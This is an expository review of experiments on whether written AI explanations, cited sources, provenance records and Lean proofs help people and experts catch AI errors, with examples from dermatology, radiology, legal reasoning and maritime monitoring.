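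GPT-4o was right roughly 70% of the time, so people who followed it more often should have become slightly more accurate, but they did not. A follow-up analysis found that reliance rose for right and wrong predictions alike, and in some conditions rose more for the wrong ones, which may explain why. People who saw only the prediction were better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. This analysis was not planned in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. Participants also found out after every decision whether they had been right, which should have taught them when to be wary. Analysts may not get that feedback, because if they decide not to send a patrol boat, they may never learn whether the ship was fishing.

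Other studies have found similar effects. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu et al., 2020) found that explanations made people follow an AI more often, even when it was wrong. iStart's trade-press report *AI explanations may do more harm than good* describes an experiment in which evaluators screened real entries to a social-impact competition. Recommendations from a language model improved their decisions, but adding a narrative explanation only made them follow the recommendations more often. *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang et al., 2025) found that explanations made medical students more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

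### When an explanation helps readers catch mistakes

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that written explanations helped in one case but not in another. The paper first appeared in April 2026 as *The Persuasion Paradox*, a name for the idea that explanations raise people's confidence and reliance without improving their decisions. In the August revision, the researchers dropped this as a general claim and concluded that the effect of explanations depends on the task.

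Two of the three studies used visual puzzles, in which people choose the picture that completes a pattern of shapes. In one, the AI's answer and other information appeared in stages, and explanations made participants more confident but no more accurate. The other compared separate groups on *error recovery*, or how well people recover from a wrong AI answer. Error recovery was 16.2% in the group that saw written explanations and 37.5% in the group that instead saw the probability the AI assigned to each option.

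The difference just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = .055), so it is weaker evidence against prose than it looks. The two groups also used different AI systems and different puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced the answers that came with explanations, while a specialised neural network called DCNet produced the probabilities. The researchers chose ten puzzles for each group so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four, but the explanation group's wrong answers may have been harder to spot even without the explanations.

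The third study used logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. Readers given written explanations from ChatGPT-5 were more accurate than those given expert-written explanations, probabilities or the answer alone (p < .001), and they were the only group to beat the AI's own accuracy of 60%. They also recovered from more of the AI's errors and rated their explanations clearer than readers of the expert-written ones did, so the text people like best can also be the text that helps them most.

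Cohen and colleagues suggest that prose suits a verbal problem because readers are already thinking in words and can check the argument in that form. For a visual puzzle, they have to turn the sentences back into shapes, which takes effort. If that is right, a chart may help an analyst more when she judges whether a ship's track looks like trawling, and text may help more when she checks the inference about its transponder.

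The content of the explanations may also matter. The researchers asked ChatGPT-5 for a sentence or two on every answer option, including those it did not choose, so readers could compare the alternatives much as they could with Palod and colleagues' arguments for and against. But the expert-written explanations also covered the alternatives and helped less, so this cannot be the whole reason.

Verbal explanations don't always help either. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) gave 559 people ten LSAT-style problems with an AI's answer alone, its full reasoning followed by the answer, or the answer alongside a summary of the reasoning. Summaries made people trust the AI and enjoy using it more, but did not improve their performance. With one openly available model that wrote at great length, people who saw the full reasoning did worse than those who saw only the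 answer. A summary of how a model reached one answer may be less useful than a comparison of all the answers, but the two studies differ in too many ways to confirm this.

### Does easy reading make a claim seem truer?

*Processing fluency* is the ease with which a person takes in information. It describes the reader's experience rather than the fluency of the text, so it depends partly on what the reader already knows. Psychologists use it to explain why people tend to judge a statement truer when it is easy to read. If this bias affects the analyst, she may find the case against the *Corrin Bay* stronger in the summary than in the log merely because the summary is easier to read, even though it contains less evidence.

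The most relevant result comes from Fernandes and colleagues, who found that people in all three of their groups greatly overestimated how many problems they had solved. A further analysis linked this to how pleasant people found the AI to use, but not to how much they trusted it. The researchers consider that consistent with processing fluency, because a smooth experience could make people feel that they have understood a problem. But they did not vary pleasantness independently, so people may instead have enjoyed the AI more because they thought they were doing well. People who saw only an answer were also overconfident. The analysis also concerns how people judged their own performance, not whether they judged a statement true.

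The other experiments give the idea mixed support at best. In Palod and colleagues' study, a short summary should have been easier to read than a long chain of thought, and more people found it helpful, but people accepted fewer answers with the summary. In Marusich and colleagues' study, the three explanations were similar in length and reading difficulty, so ease of reading is unlikely to explain any differences between them. The study mainly found that people relied more on a prediction with a neutral explanation than on one with no explanation, possibly because the explanation gave them reasons.

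In Lim and colleagues' study, participants rated plain steps the easiest format to understand (4.12 out of 5) and the one they would most rely on (4.04), as processing fluency would predict. But they also located errors best in plain steps. Readers may trust text more when it is easy to follow and still have more attention left for checking it.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of easy reading, because they changed the content or structure along with the wording, or compared an explanation with no explanation. A direct test would present the same facts in the same order in two texts of equal length, one easy to read and one awkward, and pair each with a mixture of right and wrong conclusions. If readers of the easy text accepted more of both kinds of conclusion, processing fluency would be a good explanation. If they accepted more right conclusions and fewer wrong ones, the easier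 wording would have helped them think. Before testing domain experts, researchers would have to find out which text they find easier, since it may be the more technical one.

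## Testing whether prose helps experts decide

Experts can often check an AI's conclusion without its explanation, unlike most of the students and volunteers in those experiments. This ability might protect experts from a persuasive explanation, or make the explanation unnecessary. Researchers have tested this mainly on physicians, using AI systems that gave a single diagnosis or recommendation and were not full agents.

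### What experts ask for

Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, surveyed 33 physicians, of whom 88% agreed that it was important for an AI to explain its diagnosis. The physicians compared textual, visual and combined explanations, and rated a written report combined with a box around the relevant part of the image as the most understandable, complete, quick and applicable. But with all the kinds of explanation taken together, half of the participants trusted false diagnoses.

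*Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels and Penders, 2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The AI experts emphasised technical characteristics and performance figures, while the clinicians wanted to know how to act on an output in their own work. What the clinicians wanted need not conflict with transparency. In the coast-guard example, seeing the agent's inference about the transponder would prompt the analyst to phone the coast station.

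Lay people may want slightly different explanations than experts do. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a news report from November, describes a study in which physicians and people standing in for patients both valued explanations of causes and mechanisms, but the stand-ins were significantly more satisfied with *counterfactual* explanations, which describe what would have changed the diagnosis.

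The five people with a defence background who read Blom and colleagues' maritime explanations mostly preferred the fuller versions. All of this evidence is about what experts like.

### Skin diseases, with and without written reasons

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured decisions in two online experiments run in 2024. The preprint appeared in December 2025 and the final article in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026.

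In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training looked at photographs of moles and decided whether each was a harmless nevus or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. In the second, 153 primary care physicians, with six years' experience on average, looked at photographs of a wide range of skin diseases and listed as many as three diagnoses for each, starting with the most likely. A group of 320 medical students did the same task.

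Everyone judged 12 images with the help of an image classifier. The researchers chose the images so that the classifier was right on 10 of the 12 for lay people and on an average of 9.5 for physicians. Each participant saw its predictions in one of four forms:

- the diagnosis and the classifier's confidence in it;
- a heat map of the areas that had influenced the classifier most;
- three similar photographs with the same diagnosis;
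- written reasons for the diagnosis from GPT-4V, a language model that accepts images.

Some participants made their own diagnosis first, then decided again after seeing the AI's advice. The others saw the advice together with the image and reconsidered after the advice had disappeared. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, between diagnosing alone and diagnosing with the AI.

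| Shown to participants | Lay people, AI right | Lay people, AI wrong | Lay people, overall | Physicians, first diagnosis | Physicians, any of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 | +25.8 | +45.0 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 | +21.6 | +48.8 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 | +21.0 | +43.8 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 | +17.7 | +36.9 |

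Written reasons raised lay people's accuracy the most when the AI was right and lowered it the most when the AI was wrong. Neither change differed significantly from the change with the prediction alone, but the gap between the two did (p = .032). Lay people's accuracy therefore depended more on the AI's accuracy when they read reasons than when they saw only the prediction.

Whether that helps them overall depends on how often the AI is right. If r is the share of correct predictions, the expected changes are

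written reasons: 13.4r − 21.1(1 − r)

prediction alone: 8.6r − 14.6(1 − r)

With 10 correct predictions out of 12, these formulas give roughly the overall gains in the table. The two formulas give equal results when r is about 0.58, and below that the bare prediction is better. When r falls below about 0.61, people who read the reasons would do worse than with no AI. This assumes they would react to each piece of advice as they did in the experiment, but people would probably become more careful if they kept seeing the AI fail.

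Almost all of the lay people's improvement came from recognising harmless moles, where accuracy rose by 11.1 points. Their accuracy on melanomas rose by half a point, which was not significant.

Lay people also had trouble telling good reasons from bad ones. Three dermatologists rated how correct and informative the explanations were. When the AI was right, lay people gained significantly more from poorly rated written reasons than from poorly rated heat maps or similar images. In one case, the classifier mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V justified this by writing that one half of the mole did not match the other. Participants had learned in a tutorial that asymmetry is a standard warning sign, but harmless moles can be asymmetrical too.

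The physicians' results seem to show the opposite pattern. Their first diagnosis improved most with the prediction alone and least with written reasons, and when the AI was wrong, their accuracy hardly changed with any of the four. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe quotes Xu's interpretation that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training, whereas non-experts use the explanation to form an opinion.

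The ranking of the four forms is uncertain for physicians. Written reasons scored 8.1 points below the bare prediction, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from 20.7 points worse to 4.4 points better). The 153 physicians were split into eight groups, one for each combination of explanation and order, so each group had only about 19 people. If an answer counts as correct when any of the three diagnoses is right, the heat map ranks first, though written reasons still rank last.

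### Why the physicians seemed hard to mislead

Wrong suggestions from the AI could not have lowered the physicians' accuracy much, because it was already low. Without the AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, partly because they had to work from a photograph without the patient's age, history or a physical examination. Even if every physician had copied every wrong suggestion, their average accuracy on the images the AI got wrong would have fallen by only about 11.5 points, assuming those images were about as hard as the rest.

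Lay people had only two answers to choose from. Whenever the AI was wrong, the other answer was right, so anyone who switched to the AI's answer gave up a correct one. The same tendency to defer would have lowered lay people's accuracy a lot and physicians' accuracy hardly at all.

The physicians often ignored good advice as well. On the four diseases that the researchers analysed, the classifier was right about 80% of the time, and physicians could have matched that by copying it. With its help, their first diagnosis was right about 33% of the time, and one of their three diagnoses was right about 60% of the time. Many seem to have listed the AI's suggestion as a possibility without putting it first. This caution also protected them from bad suggestions.

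Xu and colleagues also counted "deferential" participants, meaning those who got no image right when the AI was wrong. This is a poor measure of deference on a hard task. Suppose that a physician never looks at the AI and has an 11.5% chance of being right on each image. The AI is wrong on about 2.5 images, and the chance that the physician also misses all of those is

0.885^2.5 ≈ 0.74

About three-quarters of such physicians would count as deferential. A lay person who is right 69.7% of the time and faces two mistaken predictions would have only about a 9% chance (0.303²) of counting as deferential.

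The same problem affects the finding that deferential participants were less accurate without the AI (among lay people, 65.8% against 72.5%). People who are weaker at the task would meet the definition of deferential more often even if they ignored the AI. Xu's warning, reported in Zewe's article, that the people who could benefit most from AI are often the most likely to be led astray may still be true.

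The medical students provide a fairer comparison because they did the same task as the physicians. After adjustment for age, experience and other factors, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 points higher among students than among physicians (p = .037), and 7.3 points lower among participants who knew more about skin disease (p = .005). These results suggest that expertise matters, but if the students were less accurate on their own, part of the difference comes from the definition of deference. The statistical tables contain an estimate for physicians under 18, so at least one participant must have entered the wrong age or not been a physician.

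The classifier was also more reliable in the experiment than it would be in a clinic. Its average accuracy across the physicians' four main diseases was 47.8% in testing, but the researchers selected images to raise it to about 80% for the experiment. Physicians using it on ordinary patients would have to reject far more mistakes.

Written reasons did have one benefit for physicians. Among those who read them, the more accurate physicians were also more confident, with a correlation of 0.49 compared with 0.08 without the AI (p = .018 for the difference). This pattern held when the AI was wrong. Confidence that matches ability helps a physician decide whether to send a patient to a dermatologist. But written reasons also raised physicians' average confidence by 3.5 points, the most of any form, while improving their accuracy the least.

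### What the physicians were reading

The written reasons did not describe how the classifier had reached its diagnosis, because GPT-4V wrote them without access to the classifier's workings. The researchers sent GPT-4V the photograph and the classifier's diagnosis and asked it to explain the diagnosis. Its instructions were the same when the diagnosis was wrong, so it would have argued for whichever label it received, much like the model that wrote one-sided arguments in Palod and colleagues' study.

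The heat maps and similar images, by contrast, came from the classifier's own calculations. The experiment therefore varied both whether the explanation was in words and whether it had any connection to the system that made the decision. Physicians who gave the text little weight may have been right. The reasons might have helped more if they had come from an accurate record.

The instructions also limited GPT-4V to listing criteria it was certain of, which gave it no room to express doubt. A dermatologist explaining a difficult case would normally mention findings that did not fit the diagnosis. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt may have produced a confident tone.

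According to the study, lay people deferred because a fluent narrative connected what is visible in the image to a conclusion. However, the prompt asked for reasons in bullet points, as short as possible, so the study is good evidence about brief verbal reasons but weaker evidence about prose. A connected paragraph might persuade people more, or it might give them more to question.

### Radiologists and step-by-step explanations

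In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues found that a longer explanation helped experts. They recruited 101 radiologists in the United States who averaged 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 patients from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, using a short case description and at least one CT or MRI scan.

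One of the four groups was a control group without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output as an ordinary answer, as a list of five possible diagnoses with a reason for each, or as a step-by-step explanation of one diagnosis. Unlike in the dermatology experiments, the same model made the diagnosis and wrote the text.

Radiologists who were given the step-by-step explanation were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI (p = .001) and 7.2 points more accurate than those given the ordinary answer (p = .040). The ordinary answer improved accuracy by 5.0 points and the list by 2.5, but neither improvement was significant.

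But the prompts changed GPT-4's diagnoses as well as its explanations. It was right on 16 of the 20 cases when it explained step by step, 15 with the ordinary prompt, and 13 when it gave a list, counting only its first choice. In one case, a 59-year-old woman had a mass in an eye that had been blind for years, along with signs of cancer elsewhere. The step-by-step version correctly identified a melanoma that had spread from the eye. The list put metastatic carcinoma first and did not include melanoma.

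One extra correct GPT-4 diagnosis in 20 cases can raise a group's accuracy by up to five points, which would be most of the step-by-step version's 7.2-point advantage over the ordinary answer. When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the step-by-step version was still ahead (p = .016). But it had no significant effect when they looked only at cases where all three versions were equally right or wrong. In these cases, radiologists were right 94.0% of the time with steps, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the ordinary answer. The researchers point out that this comparison leaves out the cases in which the AI's help made the most difference.

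They suggest that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists recognise GPT-4's mistakes. The share of cases in which radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4 supports this only in comparison with the list:

| GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation | Ordinary answer | List of five | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
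| Diagnosis wrong, explanation right | 25.0% | 63.3% | No cases |
| Both wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the steps as with the ordinary answer. The steps helped by leading radiologists to accept more correct diagnoses, especially those with faulty explanations. They may have known from the scan that the diagnosis was right and cared little about the reasons, or they may not have noticed the faults. Either way, GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, so following it more often would usually have raised their scores.

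Physicians deferred most to GPT-4's wrong answers when they saw the list. Spitzer and colleagues think that physicians may take five named possibilities for a complete set and stop looking for a sixth. In Palod and colleagues' study, arguments for and against an answer had seemed to help novices. The difference may be that those novices saw arguments against the AI's answer, whereas GPT-4's list put its top answer first and explained why the others fitted less well. The comparison is rough, though, because GPT-4 made different mistakes with each prompt.

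Unlike the dermatology experiments, the study also does not compare text with a prediction alone. Its ordinary answers averaged 63 words and could include brief reasons, while its step-by-step explanations averaged 189 words. The study therefore suggests that a longer explanation can be better than a short one. That is compatible with the dermatology experiments, which weakly suggest that short reasons add nothing to a diagnosis and a confidence score.

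The researchers call the longer text a chain of thought, but their published example gives the diagnosis first and the supporting findings afterwards. It reads like a justification, and the experiment did not test whether those findings had led GPT-4 to its answer. The findings were still useful to a radiologist, who could check the scan to see whether the liver contained masses. Radiologists rated the advice as similarly helpful in all the groups, so their ratings would have given a hospital little basis for choosing a format.

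### When experts follow a bad reason

Some experts, such as those who screen innovation proposals, have no scan to check. In the screening experiment that iStart reported, a narrative explanation cancelled the benefit of a bare recommendation. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, an article from a technology consultancy, describes the experiment in more detail. The 228 experienced evaluators assessed nearly 50 entries to an MIT innovation challenge. They worked without AI, with a language model's recommendation to pass or reject each entry, or with the recommendation and a written rationale. The researchers compared their decisions with those of four experts.

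The rationale did the most harm when the model recommended rejection. With a rationale, evaluators agreed with more of these recommendations and rejected more proposals that the experts would have kept. Overall agreement with the AI was about 75% with or without a rationale, so the problem doesn't show up in that figure.

The researchers suggest that people give negative information extra weight and find rejection easier to justify, and that a fluent rationale gives them that justification. An explanation of why an agent did not flag a ship might similarly give a busy analyst a reason to do nothing.

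This result is less encouraging than the radiology study's, perhaps partly because of the task. A radiologist can check a claim about a liver against the scan, but an early proposal contains little evidence of whether the idea will work. Even the four experts' decisions are opinions about the future, so an evaluator who disagreed with them was not necessarily wrong.

Physicians can also follow bad advice when they have the evidence in front of them. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a trial in Lahore by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers. They worked through six written cases and could consult an AI. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the AI's suggestions. This group averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning,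 compared with 84.9% for the group given accurate suggestions.

In one planted error, the AI suggested amyotrophic lateral sclerosis for a woman whose symptoms and blood test pointed to myasthenia gravis, another cause of muscle weakness. It cited an electrical test of her muscles that the physicians had never received. An expert could have noticed the missing test by comparing the text with the patient's file, without knowing how the AI worked.

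Bihorac also describes a 2023 study led by Sarah Jabbour, in which 457 American clinicians assessed patients with acute respiratory failure. Systematically biased AI predictions reduced their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points compared with working alone. Showing them which areas of the chest X-ray the model had used did little to help. So visual explanations do not reliably protect experts either, and the physicians in the dermatology study were probably resilient largely because they made few correct diagnoses to begin with.

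*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), which discusses the dermatology study alongside other clinical research, also concludes that deference depends on the user and the task. It notes that almost every kind of explanation has changed how much weight clinicians give AI advice, without necessarily making them better at telling good advice from bad.

### Seeing the AI's answer first

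An expert who sees the AI's answer before forming an opinion may look for evidence that supports it and overlook the rest. Psychologists call this *anchoring*. An explanation could make anchoring worse by directing the expert's attention. In the dermatology study, for example, a physician who read that a rash had a certain border might see that border in an ambiguous photograph.

Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. They report that the share of deferential physicians was 19 percentage points higher when physicians saw written reasons first than when they diagnosed alone first. This was the largest increase for any of the four forms. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Xu's department at Columbia University (DBMI), describes clinicians as "noticeably more likely to defer" in this situation.

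After adjustment for other differences between the physicians, however, the increase was 12.1 points and not significant (p = .150). The average increase of 8.4 points among lay people was not significant after adjustment either. As described earlier, the measure can also count physicians as deferential merely because the images are hard. The order had no significant effect on final accuracy for either physicians (p = .572) or lay people (p = .650).

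Spitzer and colleagues cite contrary research, in which diagnostic suggestions improved physicians' accuracy when they arrived before the physician had formed a hypothesis but helped very little afterwards. The two positions are compatible because early advice has more influence, whether it is right or wrong. The better order therefore depends partly on how reliable the AI is and on which mistakes do the most harm.

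Deciding first also has an advantage unrelated to anchoring. If the analyst writes down her judgement of the *Corrin Bay*'s track before she opens the agent's summary, the coast guard has a record of what she thought without help. Over many ships, it could count how often the summary changed a right decision into a wrong one, and the reverse. Without that record, the coast guard could not tell whether an analyst who agreed with the agent had reached the same conclusion herself or deferred to it. However, the extra step takes time, and she may not have enough if the agent flags hundreds of ships.

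### Can an explanation get in an expert's way?

Research on teaching may explain why written reasons seemed to help physicians less than lay people. Guidance that helps novices can become useless or even harmful as they gain experience, which is called the *expertise reversal effect*. A beginner in algebra learns well from a solution with every step written out, because working out the steps alone would take all of their attention. An advanced student already knows the steps as a familiar pattern. Reading them and reconciling them with the student's own method leaves less attention for the problem.

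A physician who recognises a rash at a glance might be in the same position when reading a list of its features. The effect would also fit Palod and colleagues' finding that people who already knew an answer were no better at judging the AI when given an explanation, and possibly worse. But both that finding and the physicians' result could be due to chance.

The physicians in that study were also not very expert at the task. They were generalists who identified about one photograph in nine, and the expertise reversal effect applies to people who can already do most of the work themselves. The radiologists were closer to that level, and the longer explanation seemed to help them. On cases in their own subspecialty, radiologists with step-by-step explanations were 13.0 points more accurate than those without AI, while those with the ordinary, shorter answer were 7.9 points more accurate. If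 detailed guidance had hindered them, they should have been less accurate with the steps than with the ordinary answer.

Xu and colleagues say the medical students' results confirmed that the task did not favour particular explanations. These results do not support the case for written reasons either. If inexperience made written reasons useful, the students should have gained more from them than from the other forms.

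A proper test would give novices and experts the same cases, with the same right and wrong predictions, and vary only whether they read an explanation. The experts would need to be able to usually decide these cases well without help, so that any harm from bad advice would be visible. If the explanation improved the novices' decisions and worsened the experts', that would be evidence for the effect. Experts rejecting more bad advice than novices would not be evidence for it, since their knowledge gives them other ways to spot a mistake.

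Even then, the effect concerns guidance about things the expert already knows. GPT-4V gave only this kind of guidance, listing visible signs of a disease and nothing about the classifier. The agent's inference about the transponder is different because the analyst could not know it from experience.

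## Giving experts both the prose and the record

The coast guard could give the analyst the summary and let her open the evidence behind each sentence, much as Blom and colleagues put their system's rules in footnotes. How much this helps depends on which evidence each sentence links to. If "disappeared from the plot" linked to the position reports, she could confirm the gap in the signal but would not learn that the agent had inferred concealment from it. If it linked to line 4 of the log, she would see that inference but not whether it was true.

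### Sources beside an answer

In medicine, developers widely treat cited sources as the main safeguard against a language model's errors, assuming physicians will check them. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested what physicians do with such sources. The system in the study, CORA, answers questions about skin disease. It is closer to an agent than the image classifier in the dermatology experiments, because it plans a search of guidelines and a textbook, checks whether the passages it found are sufficient, and searches again up to twice if not. A language model then picks an answer and lists the passages it used.

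Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. They first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and the cited passages, with relevant sentences highlighted. They rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own. CORA gave no argument for its choice, so the study tested sources without explanatory prose.

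Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The published counts also show how often CORA and the physicians were right to begin with:

| Physician's first answer | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 473 | 48 |
| Wrong | 171 | 44 |

CORA was right in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5%, so physicians would have done better still by copying it every time.

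Because accuracy alone can hide deference, Chanda and colleagues used two measures from earlier work by Schemmer and colleagues. *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases in which physicians adopted CORA's correct answer after starting with a wrong one. *Relative self-reliance* is the share in which they kept their own correct answer when CORA was wrong:

relative AI reliance = 110 ÷ 171 = 64.3%

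relative self-reliance = 31 ÷ 48 = 64.6%

Someone who always copied CORA would score 100% on AI reliance and 0% on self-reliance, and someone who always ignored it would score the reverse. The physicians scored near 64% on both, which suggests that they weighed the advice but made mistakes in both directions. They abandoned 23 right answers in all, 17 of them when CORA was wrong. CORA had agreed with the other six, so those changes may have been slips.

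The picture changes when the cases are split by whether the physician thought that at least one passage supported CORA's answer:

| | Supporting passage | No supporting passage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice adopted | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Wrong advice resisted | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians rejected almost all the wrong advice when they saw no support, but also two-thirds of the correct advice. When they did see support, they came close to deferring, adopting 77% of the correct advice and 65% of the wrong advice (15 of 23 cases). The pooled self-reliance of 64.6% is therefore not representative of their behavior in either situation.

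Perceived support was only a weak sign that CORA was right. In the cases where only one side was right, physicians found a supporting passage for 71% of CORA's correct answers (121 of 171) and 48% of its wrong ones (23 of 48). Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage about the right disease or drug can look like support even if it lacks the fact needed to answer the question.

The study does not show that apparent support caused physicians to accept wrong advice. Physicians judged support themselves after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already doubted their first answer may have been more likely both to see support in a passage and to switch. The researchers told participants to rate support separately from whether they believed the answer, but an instruction cannot rule this out. The sample is also small, and the 95% confidence interval for the 8 of 23 runs from 17% to 53%. No group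 saw CORA's answers without sources, so the study cannot show whether sources made physicians more or less likely to accept wrong advice than the answer alone would have.

Even a source that fully supports an answer does not show how the system reached it. CORA's language model was told to use only the passages and to list the ones it used, but it generates that list like any other text. Searching for passages raised the same model's accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points on the kind of questions the physicians saw, so it could probably have answered most of them from memory. The gain was 10.9 points on case reports published after its training, so the passages must have contributed more there. In either case, a guideline can help a physician judge whether a treatment is right, but not whether CORA would give the same answer for a slightly different patient.

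### Links from each statement to the work behind it

Research agents do more work than their readers could repeat, so readers rely more on the links in the reports to check it. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that takes a dataset and a broad question and works for up to 12 hours. In an average run, it executes 42,000 lines of code, reads 1,500 papers, and writes three or four reports. Every statement in the reports cites either a paper or a notebook containing the agent's code and results. Edison Scientific, the company that makes the agent, says in *Announcing Kosmos* that a reader can trace each conclusion to particular lines of code or passages.

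Scientists audited 102 statements from three of these reports. They marked a statement as supported if they could reproduce it with their own analysis or find backing for it in the literature. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

| Basis of the statement | Accurate |
|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 (85.5%) |
| Published literature | 23 of 28 (82.1%) |
| Interpretation combining the two | 11 of 19 (57.9%) |
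| All statements | 81 of 102 (79.4%) |

The scientists could not see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. This made the audit more independent, but the results show only how often the statements were true, not how often the citations supported them. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) proposes two measures of these links. *Provenance coverage* is the share of claims that a reader can trace to a source, and *provenance soundness* is whether the cited source supports the claim. An agent that attached an irrelevant notebook to every sentence could have complete coverage and no soundness. *Scientist One*, which sets a similar standard, describes an audit of 60 papers written by four research systems. Every system used for comparison had at least one failure in the chain from claim to evidence.

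Interpretations held up worst, and they are also the hardest statements to check through a link. In one run, Kosmos studied why cooling protects the brains of mice. It found that certain building blocks of DNA and RNA had decreased while the finished products had increased, and concluded that the cells were recycling old material. To rule out the possibility that they were making new material from scratch, it looked for correlations between the products and the raw ingredients and found none. Anyone who opened the notebook could confirm that there were no such correlations. But the dataset recorded how much of each substance was present at one moment, not how fast cells were producing it, so production from scratch remained possible, as Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge. A biochemist might notice this problem just by reading the sentence in the report.

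Finding a planted mistake is a different matter. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, built a research agent that saves each query, result and version of its code in an ordered record. A separate *audit agent* can search that record, answer questions about it and rerun analyses. The researchers took a paper describing one of the agent's projects, on predicting the effects of mutations in proteins, and inserted errors that misrepresented the results. Eight reviewers had an hour each to find them:

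| Each group had four reviewers | Paper and code | Paper, code, full record and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 21 | 33 |
| Reports that matched a planted error | 1 (4.8%) | 14 (42.4%) |
| Different planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.5 |

The code barely helped reviewers who had only an hour to read it. The comparison is small, though, and it changes both how full the record is and whether reviewers have help searching it. The result can't separate these two effects, because some planted errors may have contradicted only the agent's logs, which the first group did not have. Reports that matched no planted error may also have been correct, because the paper could have contained real mistakes.

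A test without human reviewers gives a better idea of why some records are more useful than others. Queen and colleagues altered 25 of 50 claims from each of three systems and had language models look for the changes. Their score reaches 1 only if the auditor flags every altered claim and no others. For DiscoveryAgent, the strongest auditor scored 0.965 with the record and 0.268 with the report alone. Auditors did less well with the records of Kosmos. Only three of six noticed that a figure for data coverage had been changed from 44.3% to 58.7%. The true value was hard to find because the dataset summary only pointed to another file that held it. The comparison comes from DiscoveryAgent's developers, who had every reason to organise their records for this kind of search.

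An audit agent's reply is also generated text and can be wrong. In one session, the agent reported a numerical error, then withdrew the claim after the reviewer pointed to a figure in the paper. It had confused two quantities. A reply that cites a file and line at least gives the expert something short to check. For the *Corrin Bay*, the analyst could ask what the agent did to rule out a radio fault, and the reply should lead her only to a search of the fault register.

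### Proofs that a computer has checked

Mathematicians can attach a formal proof, which is much stronger than a source. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof is one in which every step has been checked, in practice by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs, and the code does not compile if the proof has a gap.

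In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by one of its models, and about 45% came with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post from a project that teaches mathematicians to use Lean, explains how to tell what such code certifies. It begins with a statement in Lean that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

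The real theorem concerns positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false. Lean accepts it as a statement, though no proof of it will compile. A formal statement that is true but weaker than the paper's claim is more troublesome, because the proof compiles and certifies the wrong thing. About 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code have code that does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves an algebra conjecture open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never said that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume that it did.

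So an expert still has to compare the formal statement with the readable one. This is usually quick for someone who knows Lean, but not always. The company Axiom produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of symmetry. The definitions needed to understand the theorem's statement take up around 5,600 lines of code, and according to Xena, nobody was known to have carefully checked all of them. Running the check can also take a lot of computing power. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and compiling it took a machine with 96 processor cores.

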